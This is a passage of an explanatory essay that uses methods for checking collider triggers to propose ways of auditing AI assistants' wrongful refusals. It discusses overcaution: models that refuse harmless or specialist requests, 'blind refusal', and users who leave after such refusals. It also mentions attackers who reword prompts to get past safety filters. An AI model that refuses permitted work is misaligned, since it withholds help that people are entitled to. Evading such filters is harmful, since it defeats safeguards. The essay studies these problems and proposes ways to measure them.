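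The ATLAS trigger selects the crossing exactly one turn of the ring (89 microseconds) after another trigger fires, when the same two bunches meet again. Bunches that produce more collisions therefore supply more of the sample, but the selection doesn't depend on what happens in the recorded crossing.

A check can also catch an example without anyone recognizing it. If software correctly dismissed 99.999% of ordinary crossings, it would still flag about 1,200 of the 120 million, and perhaps only one of those would contain the process in question. The 3/N rule assumes that reviewers recognize every error they see. If they recognize only half, the limit doubles to 6/N.

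Physicists can enlarge the sample with collisions they recorded by accident. A trigger usually accepts a crossing because of one collision, but the detector also records the dozens of others in the same crossing, known as pile-up. *A Bottom Line for the LHC Data by Leveraging Pileup* (Nachman and Rubbo, 2016) proposed setting aside the collision that fired the trigger and treating the rest as a random sample. If ATLAS could use the pile-up in all 3,000 events it stores each second, it would cover 120 million crossings in about 11 hours.

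ATLAS has since tried the method on events from its single-electron and single-muon triggers. *Using pile-up collisions as an abundant source of low-energy hadronic physics processes* (2024) reports that the resulting sample for 2015 to 2018 contains roughly 1 in 100,000 of the collisions the LHC delivered. Even so, the sample provides up to 50 times as many pairs of jets as the conventional single-jet triggers, which had to discard most low-energy jets.

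Pile-up has limits as a check. Physicists use tracks to tell the overlapping collisions apart, so a collision that leaves few tracks is hard to study. If a fault such as prefiring deletes a whole crossing, it deletes the pile-up too. A dedicated trigger, if one exists, is almost always better. For the upgraded LHC, Nachman and Rubbo calculated that pile-up would supply more examples of a process than the ordinary trigger only if that trigger's efficiency for the process was below about 0.03%.

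### Weighted sampling

A random sample spends most of its capacity on cases that are almost certainly correct rejections. Weighted sampling records the likelier errors more often and then corrects for having done so. As in the correction of CHIME's catalog, a case that had a probability k of entering the sample counts as 1/k cases. An invented example with a million rejects shows the benefit and the cost:

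| | Near the threshold | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Wrongful rejections | 200 | 100 |
| Share that reviewers examine | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Weight of each case | 10 | 1,000 |
| Errors found, on average | 20 | 0.1 |

The reviewers examine 1,990 cases. A simple random sample of that size would contain 0.6 errors on average, and more often than not none. With weighting, the reviewers find about 20 errors near the threshold and estimate that there are 200, give or take 45.

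They learn much less about the other rejects. Nine surveys in ten find no errors there, and the rest usually find one, which counts as 1,000. The estimate is correct on average, but any single survey will be far off. By the 3/N rule, finding no errors among 990 cases is compatible with up to 3,000 errors in that group. Weighted sampling therefore works best when people already know roughly where the errors are.

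ATLAS uses this method in its enhanced-bias runs. *Operation of the ATLAS trigger system in Run 2* (2020) describes a special menu that records 300 extra events a second for about an hour, or about a million events in total. Most are selected by a range of Level-1 criteria that favor energetic particles. The menu also includes some random crossings, which are essential because weighting cannot correct for kinds of events that had no chance of being selected. One weight per event then restores the proportions of a zero-bias sample. The data used to train GELATO came from an enhanced-bias dataset.

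ATLAS can use these samples to predict, before switching on a new trigger, how often it will fire. In a comparison of 957 high-level selections, the predictions mostly agreed with the real rates, with an average statistical uncertainty of 10% per selection. A few predictions were too low, partly because the menu's Level-1 criteria did not fully represent the events those selections needed.

### Why accepted cases cannot reveal the errors among rejects

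Both kinds of sampling require someone to look at rejects. The error rate generally can't be estimated from the accepted cases alone because of the problem of selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this problem, within machine learning, to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983. It arises when doctors give only selected patients the definitive test for a disease, so nobody knows how many of the others had it.

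*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives a simple example of two models that the available data cannot rank. Suppose outcomes are available for only 25% of cases, and half of those are good. One model predicts that every case is bad and the other that every case is good, so each is wrong for half of the observed cases. If all the hidden cases are bad, the first model is wrong 12.5% of the time overall and the second 87.5%. If all the hidden cases are good, the two figures swap. The records would be identical either way, so more data of the same kind could not show which model is better.

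Analysts can estimate the missing outcomes if the decision to accept or reject a case depends only on recorded information and every kind of case has some chance of acceptance. They can then assume that a rejected case would have turned out like accepted cases with the same recorded details.

A trigger with a fixed threshold meets the first condition but not the second, because it never accepts anything below the threshold. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova likewise find in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain every relevant factor. Prescaling can fix this. In 2012 ATLAS kept about 1 in 10,000 events whose most energetic jet was between 50 and 100 GeV, so physicists could weight each one by about 10,000.

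Human decisions often fail the first condition instead. A loan officer may reject someone because of an unrecorded impression, so applicants who look identical on paper may differ in a way that matters.

When the conditions fail, analysts can still calculate a range if they are willing to assume how different the hidden cases could be. Let p be the share of good outcomes among accepted cases of some kind. Mansouri assumes that the odds of a good outcome among hidden cases of the same kind differ from the observed odds by at most a factor Γ. The hidden share then lies between

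p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

If 80% of accepted applicants of some kind repay and Γ is 2, between 67% and 89% of similar rejected applicants would have repaid. If Γ is 5, the range is 44% to 95%. Γ can't be estimated from the accepted cases, so somebody has to choose it using other knowledge.

Revealing a few well-chosen outcomes can narrow the range considerably. Mansouri took loans with known repayments, hid some of the outcomes, and revealed about 16% of the hidden ones. Choosing these at random removed 16% of the uncertainty about a model's largest errors, while choosing those that could change the answer most removed a median of 61%. However, Mansouri measured the remaining uncertainty under an assumed value of Γ. If that value is too small, analysts may target the wrong cases.

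### Reject inference in credit scoring

Banks have tried for decades to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. Their problem is harder than the physicists' in one way. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from outcomes that never come to exist. Whether a deleted crossing contained a Higgs boson is a hidden outcome, while a rejected applicant never had a loan to repay or default on.

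Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, tested reject inference on loans that an online lender, Monedo, had approved at random. Such samples are rare, and this one included people whom the lender would normally have turned down. The researchers compared nine methods with ignoring the rejects, and only four did better overall. The best, which they designed themselves, lowered the default rate among the applicants a model would accept from 23.9% to 22.1%. Treating every reject as a future defaulter raised that rate to 31.4%.

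Kozodoi and colleagues also used a simulation to measure how misleading the accepted cases can be. One model's default rate appeared to be 1.4% when tested on previously accepted applicants, but was 21% among new ones. A method that included guesses about the rejects gave much better forecasts, even when the guesses were poor. They conclude that correcting the evaluation is more promising than correcting the model. But they needed the randomly approved loans to show that any of the methods worked on real applicants.

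A lender without such a sample might look for a shadow variable, a characteristic that helps predict repayment but does not separately influence the decision to lend. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalyzed a published credit study and a second, much larger one, and found no usable shadow variable in either. Bücker argues that this was inevitable, because a lender trying to predict repayment will use every helpful characteristic it has. The same difficulty probably applies to learned triggers, whose designers try to include every quantity that separates wanted events from background.

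### Apple tasting

Learning theorists study a version of the problem in which the system learns as it goes. They call it apple tasting, after a model Helmbold and colleagues analyzed in 2000. A learner sees apples one at a time and must either taste or discard each. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give spam filters as an example, since people rarely check the messages a filter removes.

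Suppose only one variety of apple is good and the learner doesn't know which. If someone told the learner whether each apple was good, it could discard every apple until it learned that it had discarded a good one, and it would make only that one mistake. Without that feedback, a learner that discards everything never discovers its error, so it has to taste some apples that it expects to be rotten.

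If it tastes each apple with probability k, it wastes about k × T tastes over T apples. It also discards about 1/k good apples before it tastes one. The total is

k × T + 1/k

which is smallest when k = 1/√T. With a million apples, the learner should taste 1 in 1,000, and it makes at most about 2,000 mistakes. Raman and colleagues prove that no strategy can avoid this kind of growth, in which mistakes rise with the square root of the number of apples. In the opposite problem, where only one variety is rotten, the learner can taste everything and will make just one mistake. Rare good cases among the rejects are therefore much more expensive to learn about than rare bad cases among the accepted.

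*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) shows that a learner can also succeed with fixed rules instead of random tasting, provided the problem is learnable when the correct answer is always revealed. But the learner still has to accept some cases that it would otherwise reject.

The calculation treats a wasted taste and a lost apple as equally bad. If losing a good apple is c times worse, the best tasting rate becomes √(c/T). With c = 100 and T = one million apples, it rises from 0.1% to 1%. The calculation also optimistically assumes that a taste immediately reveals whether an apple is good, but a physicist who records an extra crossing still has to recognize what is in it.

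### Second deciders and shared mistakes

Another decision-maker may already have accepted some of the cases that the first rejected. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) explains that the 2017 work on selective labels used such disagreements to set limits on the unknown outcomes. Suppose a strict loan officer approves 60% of applicants and a lenient one approves 80% of a similar group. The lenient officer's additional loans show how some of the strict officer's rejects would have behaved, but provide no information about the 20% whom the lenient officer also rejects.

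Physicists also use two selection methods to estimate how many events both missed, as in tag-and-probe and LHCb's comparison with the rest of the collision. These estimates are too low when both methods tend to miss the same events.

Learned systems may be especially likely to share mistakes because they often learn from similar data. The classifiers at CHIME and Molonglo both performed poorly on wide bursts, so agreement between them would have been poor evidence that a wide candidate was interference. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling in some of the missing outcomes with experts' decisions in cases where the experts consistently agree, which carries a similar risk. This helps if the experts are right, but if they share a prejudice, a model trained on their decisions will learn it.

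### Injections, emulators and rates

The 3/N rule applies to injections too. If a search finds all 3,000 injected bursts of one kind, it probably misses fewer than 0.1% of real bursts like them.

An emulator tests only whether the trigger does what its designers intended. ATLAS also uses software to check planned changes. From 2015 to 2018, it typically reran its high-level trigger on about a million enhanced-bias events every week, and experts compared the results with those of an earlier version. This comparison can reveal a new bug before it causes any data to be discarded, but it can't reveal a flaw that both versions share.

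Rate monitoring is best at finding large, sudden faults. ATLAS displays live rates alongside predictions based on earlier runs, adjusted for luminosity. Small losses are hidden by chance variation. If Level-1 accepts 100,000 crossings a second, the count varies by about 316 from one second to the next by chance. Over a full day the total varies by about 93,000, which is more than the 86,400 events that would be lost to a fault removing one a second. Even with a perfect prediction of the rate, the fault would barely show in a day's data, and real predictions are far less accurate.

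ATLAS also sets aside events that its high-level trigger fails to decide on, for example because the software crashes or runs out of time. From 2015 to 2018, physicists recovered 98% of about 620,000 such events by running the selection again. The annual number fell from about 412,000 to 1,507 as they fixed the causes. This form of delayed deletion works well because a crash is easy to detect, but it misses events where the trigger runs normally and makes the wrong decision, since nothing marks them for a second look.

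### Trigger-level analysis and data scouting

The remaining approach is to keep a little information about many more events. ATLAS calls its version trigger-level analysis. For certain events that pass Level-1, it stores the jets that the high-level trigger reconstructs, whether or not that trigger accepts the event. *Search for electroweak-scale dijet resonances using trigger-level analysis with the ATLAS detector* (2025) reports an average record size of 6.5 kilobytes, compared with about 1 megabyte for a full event. At its peak, ATLAS stored 27,000 of these records a second, more than 20 times the rate of full events in the main stream, using only about 15% as much bandwidth.

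The search was for a new particle that decays into two jets. At a given mass, it had up to 30 or 75 times as many events as the main stream, depending on the Level-1 threshold. It could cover masses down to 375 GeV, while conventional ATLAS searches for such jet pairs had started at 1,500 GeV. It found no sign of a new particle.

The small records let physicists see jets from events that the high-level trigger would have deleted, but not from events that Level-1 rejected. For most of the data, Level-1 required a jet above 100 GeV. The records also contain no tracks. Physicists calibrated the jets by comparing them with jets from fully recorded events, so the records were useful partly because ATLAS had also kept some events in full.

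CMS does much the same with data scouting. In *Search for dijet resonances with data scouting in proton-proton collisions* (2025), it lowered the required total jet energy from 1,050 to 250 GeV and measured the scouting trigger's performance with a separate path based on zero-bias crossings. *Search for long-lived particles decaying into muons in proton-proton collisions* (2026) uses a scouting stream that accepts muon pairs of almost any mass, at a few thousand events a second.

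Nachman and Rubbo point out that small records contain only what the planned analysis needs. A physicist who has a new idea afterward can't go back for information that nobody saved.

### Level-1 scouting

Since 2024 CMS has also been testing a system that keeps a coarse record even of crossings that Level-1 rejects. The record consists of the electrons, muons, jets and energy sums that Level-1 reconstructs. *Search for heavy long-lived charged particles with level-1 trigger scouting data* (2026) describes the first search to use these data. Each record is about 10,000 times smaller than a normal CMS event, but the records for every crossing would still be too much to store. CMS therefore kept the records from one in every 15 turns of the beam around the ring, including all 3,564 consecutive time slots in each of those turns.

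Because the scouting data kept consecutive crossings, physicists could search for heavy particles that move slowly. The muon detector's innermost and outermost layers are about 3 meters apart. A particle at nearly the speed of light covers that distance in 10 nanoseconds, but one at 30% of the speed of light takes 33, longer than the 25 nanoseconds between crossings. The slower particle's signals therefore tend to fall in different crossings. The ordinary muon trigger combines only signals from the same crossing, and it selects none of these particles below about half the speed of light. With the scouting data, physicists could join the signals afterward.

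The new search found no slow particles. For masses up to 2.6 TeV, an earlier search with ordinary triggers had set limits about 100 times stricter, because it had more data and more detail. But above about 4.5 TeV, nearly all such particles would be too slow for the ordinary triggers, and the earlier search could not have detected them at all. The new search is therefore useful as a check at these higher masses.

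Level-1 scouting also makes random sampling much faster. Sampling one turn in 15 yields about 2.7 million time slots a second, so CMS would collect 120 million in 45 seconds instead of two weeks. Scouting would probably have exposed prefiring too, because it records neighboring crossings even when the trigger rules prevent CMS from accepting them.

However, the records contain only what Level-1 reconstructed, so they omit any particle it missed. Physicists also can't confirm a strange event by examining the full data, which have been discarded. They would have to look for more examples or design a new trigger to catch future ones.

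The system is still a demonstrator, and CMS expects it to reach full capacity after the current upgrade. According to *Probing light axion-like particles in vector boson fusion at CMS*, it will then record collisions with virtually no thresholds.

### Errors that escape every check

An error can escape all seven checks if it is rare, unanticipated, and made by every decider. Nachman and Rubbo think there are probably many theories yet to be proposed whose particles would look extraordinary in the detector but would not set off any standard trigger. Suppose the LHC makes such a particle once an hour, and only its tracks are unusual.

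Suppose collisions at CMS produced an unforeseen particle once an hour, and only its tracks distinguished it from ordinary events. None of the Level-1 algorithms has yet had access to tracks, so all of them would miss it, and an emulator would reproduce their decisions exactly. If physicists recorded 100 random crossings a second, they would need about 137 years of beam for a 95% chance of capturing one example. Nobody would think to inject such a signal as a test, and losing one event an hour would not noticeably change any rate. If a buffer held the event for a few days, nothing would prompt anyone to look at it. Level-1 scouting at its present rate would probably store an example within two days of beam, but the record would resemble that of an ordinary crossing.

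Physicists can at least put an upper limit on how common such errors are. In 10 million seconds of beam, roughly a year's running, they could collect a billion random crossings at 100 a second. If they could recognize every error and found none, the error rate would probably be below 3 in a billion. But the LHC would have produced 400 trillion crossings in that time, so the trigger could still have wrongly rejected as many as 1.2 million events.

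## Which of these checks would work on AI refusals

Physicists have to check their triggers with very little evidence because they can store so few of the events they reject. AI companies could store every request their assistants refuse. Suppose an assistant refuses a million requests a day, and each request and its surrounding conversation take up 10 kilobytes. A year of refusals would take up less than 4 terabytes. ATLAS would produce that much data in under a tenth of a second if it kept every crossing. A company that deletes refused requests usually does so by choice, often to protect privacy.

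Reviewers can also judge whether a refused request was harmless by reading the record of it. Nobody has to answer the request, so review need not release anything dangerous. A bank, by contrast, would have to make a loan to find out whether a rejected applicant would repay it.

Wrong refusals are harder to identify than wrongly discarded crossings. Whether a crossing contained a Higgs boson is a matter of fact, and an accepted theory predicts how many to expect. There is no such prediction for how many legitimate questions about viruses an assistant will receive, and people disagree about which ones it should answer. Some users also disguise harmful requests as harmless ones, a problem colliders don't have.

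### Random review

If reviewers read 400 randomly chosen refusals and find that 5% were mistakes, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. At two minutes each, the reading would take about 13 hours, no matter how many requests the assistant refused in total.

The sample should come from the refusals, not from all conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an Anthropic filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, which is about 19 more refusals. If reviewers had judged half of those 19 mistaken, the estimated share of mistaken refusals would have had a margin of error of 22 percentage points. Anthropic later described the increase as refusals of harmless queries, which assumes that none of the 19 was justified. That is probably close to the truth, because the filter is meant to block help with weapons of mass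 destruction, and few ordinary conversations are about those.

A bigger sample can't correct for the reviewers' own errors. Suppose 20 of the 400 refusals were wrong, and the reviewers recognize 18 of them but also object to 19 (5%) of the 380 correct ones. They will report 37 mistakes, or about 9% instead of 5%, and reading 4,000 refusals would give much the same percentage. Some disagreements between reviewers are about values. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites research on "blind refusal", in which a model declines to help someone evade a rule whether the rule is just, unjust or absurd. Reviewers who disagree about such a rule will also disagree about whether the model was right to refuse. A company can at least have several people judge each case separately and publish how often they differ.

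Random review fails for errors that are rare but grave, such as refusing first-aid advice to someone whose child has swallowed poison. If this happens in 1 of every 100,000 refusals, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 refusals to have a 95% chance of seeing one case. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours, or about five years for one person. The reviewers would find three such cases on average. If they also wrongly objected to 1 in 1,000 of the other refusals, those three cases would be mixed in with about 300 false alarms.

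Weighted sampling would help more here than in physics, because people can list many situations in which a refusal would be dangerous, search the text for signs of them, and read a larger share of the refusals that match. The search would still miss situations that nobody listed.

Physicists can use a trigger's error rate to correct their counts for lost events, but even a precise error rate for an assistant doesn't give the people it wrongly refused the answers they needed. Companies therefore also need to give users a quick way to appeal.

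### Shadow running

When CMS ran AXOL1TL in a test crate, it lost the full record of nearly every event that only the new algorithm would have kept. But a company that tests a stricter filter this way can keep both the request and the answer, because the existing system still answers each request as usual. Reviewers can then check whether the new filter would have been right to block a given request.

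Anthropic has done this with a two-stage filter. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that it flagged 0.05% of live traffic in shadow mode. On a service with a million exchanges a day, that would be 500 flags, enough for a new sample of 400 every day. Like the published figure for Fable 5 sessions, the 0.05% doesn't show what share of the blocks would be mistakes.

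Shadow running can also expose a fault before it affects anyone. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes software that checks an AI agent's output for fabricated content. On its first day in shadow mode, a rule against repeated boilerplate wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. In live use, the false alarm would have recurred daily. The developers corrected the rule that day, and the software then ran for 26 days without flagging anything.

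Those 26 days are limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because software that raised a false alarm on one day in ten would still have a 6% chance of going 26 days without one. The developers also reran a set of prepared examples, in which the software caught all six bad ones and flagged none of the four good ones. Flagging none of four is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 53%.

Running a filter in shadow mode also can't show how people will react to it. Until the filter starts blocking requests, it gives attackers no reason to change their wording and legitimate users no reason to leave.

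### Watching a live filter

Once a filter is in use, its operators can watch for sudden changes in its scores, much as CMS shift workers watch trigger rates. Leong (2026) tested this in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* by statistically comparing recent scores with earlier ones. False alarms were 5.4 times as common on a real service's mixed traffic unless the operators first recalibrated the test on representative traffic. Physicists can predict how a trigger's rate will change with luminosity, but changes in the questions people ask an AI may be harder to predict, since a news story about a virus might double the number of questions about it overnight.

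Some monitors also fail to reach a decision. Leong limited how many tokens (word fragments) OpenAI's o3 model could use when scoring a prompt. The model gave a valid score about half the time with a limit of 46 tokens for harmless prompts and 117 for adversarial ones. With a limit of 80, most adversarial prompts would get no valid score, but a company that tested only harmless prompts would think the monitor mostly worked. The adversarial prompts also differed in length and wording, so their harmfulness may not explain the gap. Operators could set aside prompts that get no valid score, as ATLAS does with events that its high-level trigger fails to process.

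### Planted requests

Planted requests are the counterpart of injections. They can test more of the system than most physics injections do, because a tester can send them through an ordinary account, and they then go through every filter that a real request would. Outsiders can run these tests without the company's help. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, set out ways to audit how chatbots moderate election-related content across languages and interfaces.

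Testers still have to guess what real users will ask, and models that almost never refuse a laboratory's own harmless prompts have refused many specialist ones. Requests that reviewers have found were wrongly refused would make better tests. A company could remove the personal details and send those requests to every new version of the filter. This would catch old mistakes that return, but not new kinds of mistake. The company would have to keep many of its tests secret, because a public list of borderline requests that get through would help people disguise harmful ones.

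### A second model

A second model is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found some sign of this in Anthropic's filters. The probe of the main model's internal activity seemed to pick up different information than the separate language model did, and the two together resisted attacks better than either alone. But this is evidence only about catching attacks, and the two may still block the same harmless requests.

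A second model could easily confirm another filter's wrongful refusals. In Leong's results, GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, flagged 41 of 49 adversarial prompts and only 7 of 1,000 harmless ones. If its errors were independent of the other filter's, it would flag about 7 of every 1,000 harmless requests that filter had blocked. But those requests are probably unusually confusing, so it might flag 500 of them instead. A company that treated agreement as proof would then count half its wrongful refusals as correct.

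*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proposes a second layer that estimates whether a safety filter's decisions follow a company's written policy. The layer can also warn of changes in the traffic without human labels. According to the paper, there is no agreed formal definition of safety for language models, and in practice a service's definition is whatever its filter flags. A second layer of this kind cannot test whether the policy itself is right.

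Tag-and-probe has no exact equivalent, because harmless requests don't come in pairs as the muons from a Z boson do. The closest case may be a user who rephrases a refused question and gets an answer. If the two versions mean the same thing, at least one of the decisions was probably wrong. But Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Someone has to read the exchange to tell whether the refusal was a mistake or the rewording got a harmful request past the filter.

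### Users who stop asking

Refusals may hide errors much as prefiring did at CMS, because people may stop asking after a wrongful refusal. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses everything that 100 virologists ask and nothing that 900 other users ask. Everyone makes ten requests a week, and half the remaining virologists give up after each week:

| Week | Requests | Wrongful refusals | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
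| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 2 | 9,500 | 500 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 9,250 | 250 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 9,125 | 125 | 1.4% |

The filter seems to improve every week, although nobody has changed it. A perfect review of the fourth week's refusals would give an error rate of 1.4% but would not show that people had left.

There is some evidence that users leave after refusals. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who used chatbots for mental-health support, one participant responded to ChatGPT's refusals by switching to Gemini. Others gave up on the system or came to accept the refusals as a safety measure. These reactions may leave no complaint in the company's records. The study does not show how often users leave.

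The figures in *Should I Give Up Now?* (2024) are for unhelpful answers in software work, not refusals. Its regression gives unhelpful answers a coefficient of about 2.4. In a standard logistic model, that makes the odds of abandoning ChatGPT about 11 times as high after an unhelpful answer as after a helpful one. Refusals may have a similar effect, especially short ones. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* cites research in which users found brief denials more frustrating than replies that explained the reason or suggested something else.

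CMS measured prefiring with unprefirable events, which the fault could not remove. New users' first requests are a rough equivalent, because no earlier refusal could have driven those users away. In the example, the error rate among first requests would stay at 10% if the same mix of people kept signing up. A company could also track everyone it refused in a given week and compare their return rate with that of similar users it had answered. Participants in the mental-health study suggested that chatbots check in with people after a refusal, which might also reveal whether the refusal was a mistake.

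### The privacy objection

Random review and appeals both require a company to keep refused requests and usually to let someone read them. People tell assistants about illnesses, crimes and family conflicts. Refused requests are probably more sensitive than average, because sensitive subjects set off refusals. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies collect personal data only for specified purposes and keep it no longer than those purposes require.

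Stored conversations can also reach people the user never expected to read them. Gross (2026), in *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*, reports that a judge in the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve chats that users had asked it to erase. In January 2026 another judge upheld a separate order to hand over material. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but the company still holds some data from the preceding months. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page also reports 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026.

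How long a refused request is kept depends on the product and the contract. The limits for Claude come from *Data retention practices for Covered Models* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, and the last row comes from OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

| Data | Usual limit |
|---|---|
| Businesses' exchanges with Claude Fable 5 and its successors | 30 days |
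| Claude chats that a consumer deletes | 30 days |
| Consumer chats that Anthropic's systems flag as breaking its rules | 2 years |
| Safety scores for flagged chats | 7 years |
| Chats that consumers submit as feedback | 5 years |
| Exchanges under OpenAI's zero-retention contracts | Not kept |

Thirty days is long enough for random review or a prompt appeal, but too short to catch a fault like prefiring, which took two years to notice. A collider keeps the data it accepts, whereas Anthropic keeps flagged chats longer than deleted ones. After two years only the scores may remain, and like CHIME's short descriptions of rejected candidates, they can't show whether the decision was right. If the model writes the refusal itself, the chat may not be flagged, and its record could disappear sooner.

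Sampling answers much of the privacy objection, because reviewers who read 400 of a million refusals see only 0.04% of them. Companies can also remove names and other identifying details before review, although this may delete the fact that made a request harmless, such as the user's job at a poison-control center. Access controls also help. Anthropic says that by default its staff can't read the conversations it retains from businesses, and that it records every exception in a log the reviewers can't alter.

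Many businesses still object, particularly those with legal or medical secrets. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a system that lets customers store the data themselves. Automated checks look for misuse, and any flags go to the customer's own staff. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page adds that eligible firms can use the Fable models with no retention while the system rolls out. OpenAI is testing a similar approach, in which it receives the type and severity of a problem suspected by automated checks but not what the customer wrote. Customers who want to appeal can choose to share the content.

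Both systems protect privacy well, but they make it harder for the AI company to learn about its errors. Anthropic notes that human reviewers are useful for clearing false positives. If each customer clears its own false positives, a mistake that affects 100 companies may look like a minor oddity to each. OpenAI will be able to read only the cases that customers choose to share, so its evidence will have the same gap as the insurers' figures on appealed denials. Customers could narrow that gap by reporting how many flags they reviewed and how many were wrong, without sharing any content.

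### Duties to explain and review under EU law

European law gives people some rights over automated decisions, but few of them clearly apply to an assistant's refusal. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with exceptions, such as explicit consent or contractual necessity. Under those two exceptions, the person can ask for human review. The rule can cover an automatic loan rejection. A single refused question rarely has such serious effects, though suspending an account that someone needs for work might.

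The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, criticizes the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to national delegations in February, and the reform was still before the Council in June. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, made the opposite complaint, that the Council was weakening the reform by leaving more to regulators' interpretation.

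Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* says this right covers people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system. The organization that used the system must give the explanation, not the company that built it. Credit scoring counts as high-risk, but the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems like it apply only from 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). An ordinary chatbot refusal would probably fall outside these rules.

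The Digital Services Act comes closer. Its Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires hosting services to give users clear and specific reasons for restricting content those users provided. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and the custom chatbots they build. Even if they are right, a refusal usually leaves the prompt in place and withholds only the assistant's answer. Article 17 would fit the removal of a custom chatbot or the suspension of an account much better.

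On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the same law. From January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). These duties cover the search function, but how far they extend to ordinary chat is unsettled.

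A right to review is worth little if the reviewer can't see the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe says the share of cases in which social media platforms supply the disputed content has stopped rising. Giving researchers access to data may be a better way to check refusals, because it doesn't depend on users appealing. Approved researchers could ask OpenAI for a random sample of refusals, but they would first have to connect their study to a risk the law recognizes, such as harm to public health.
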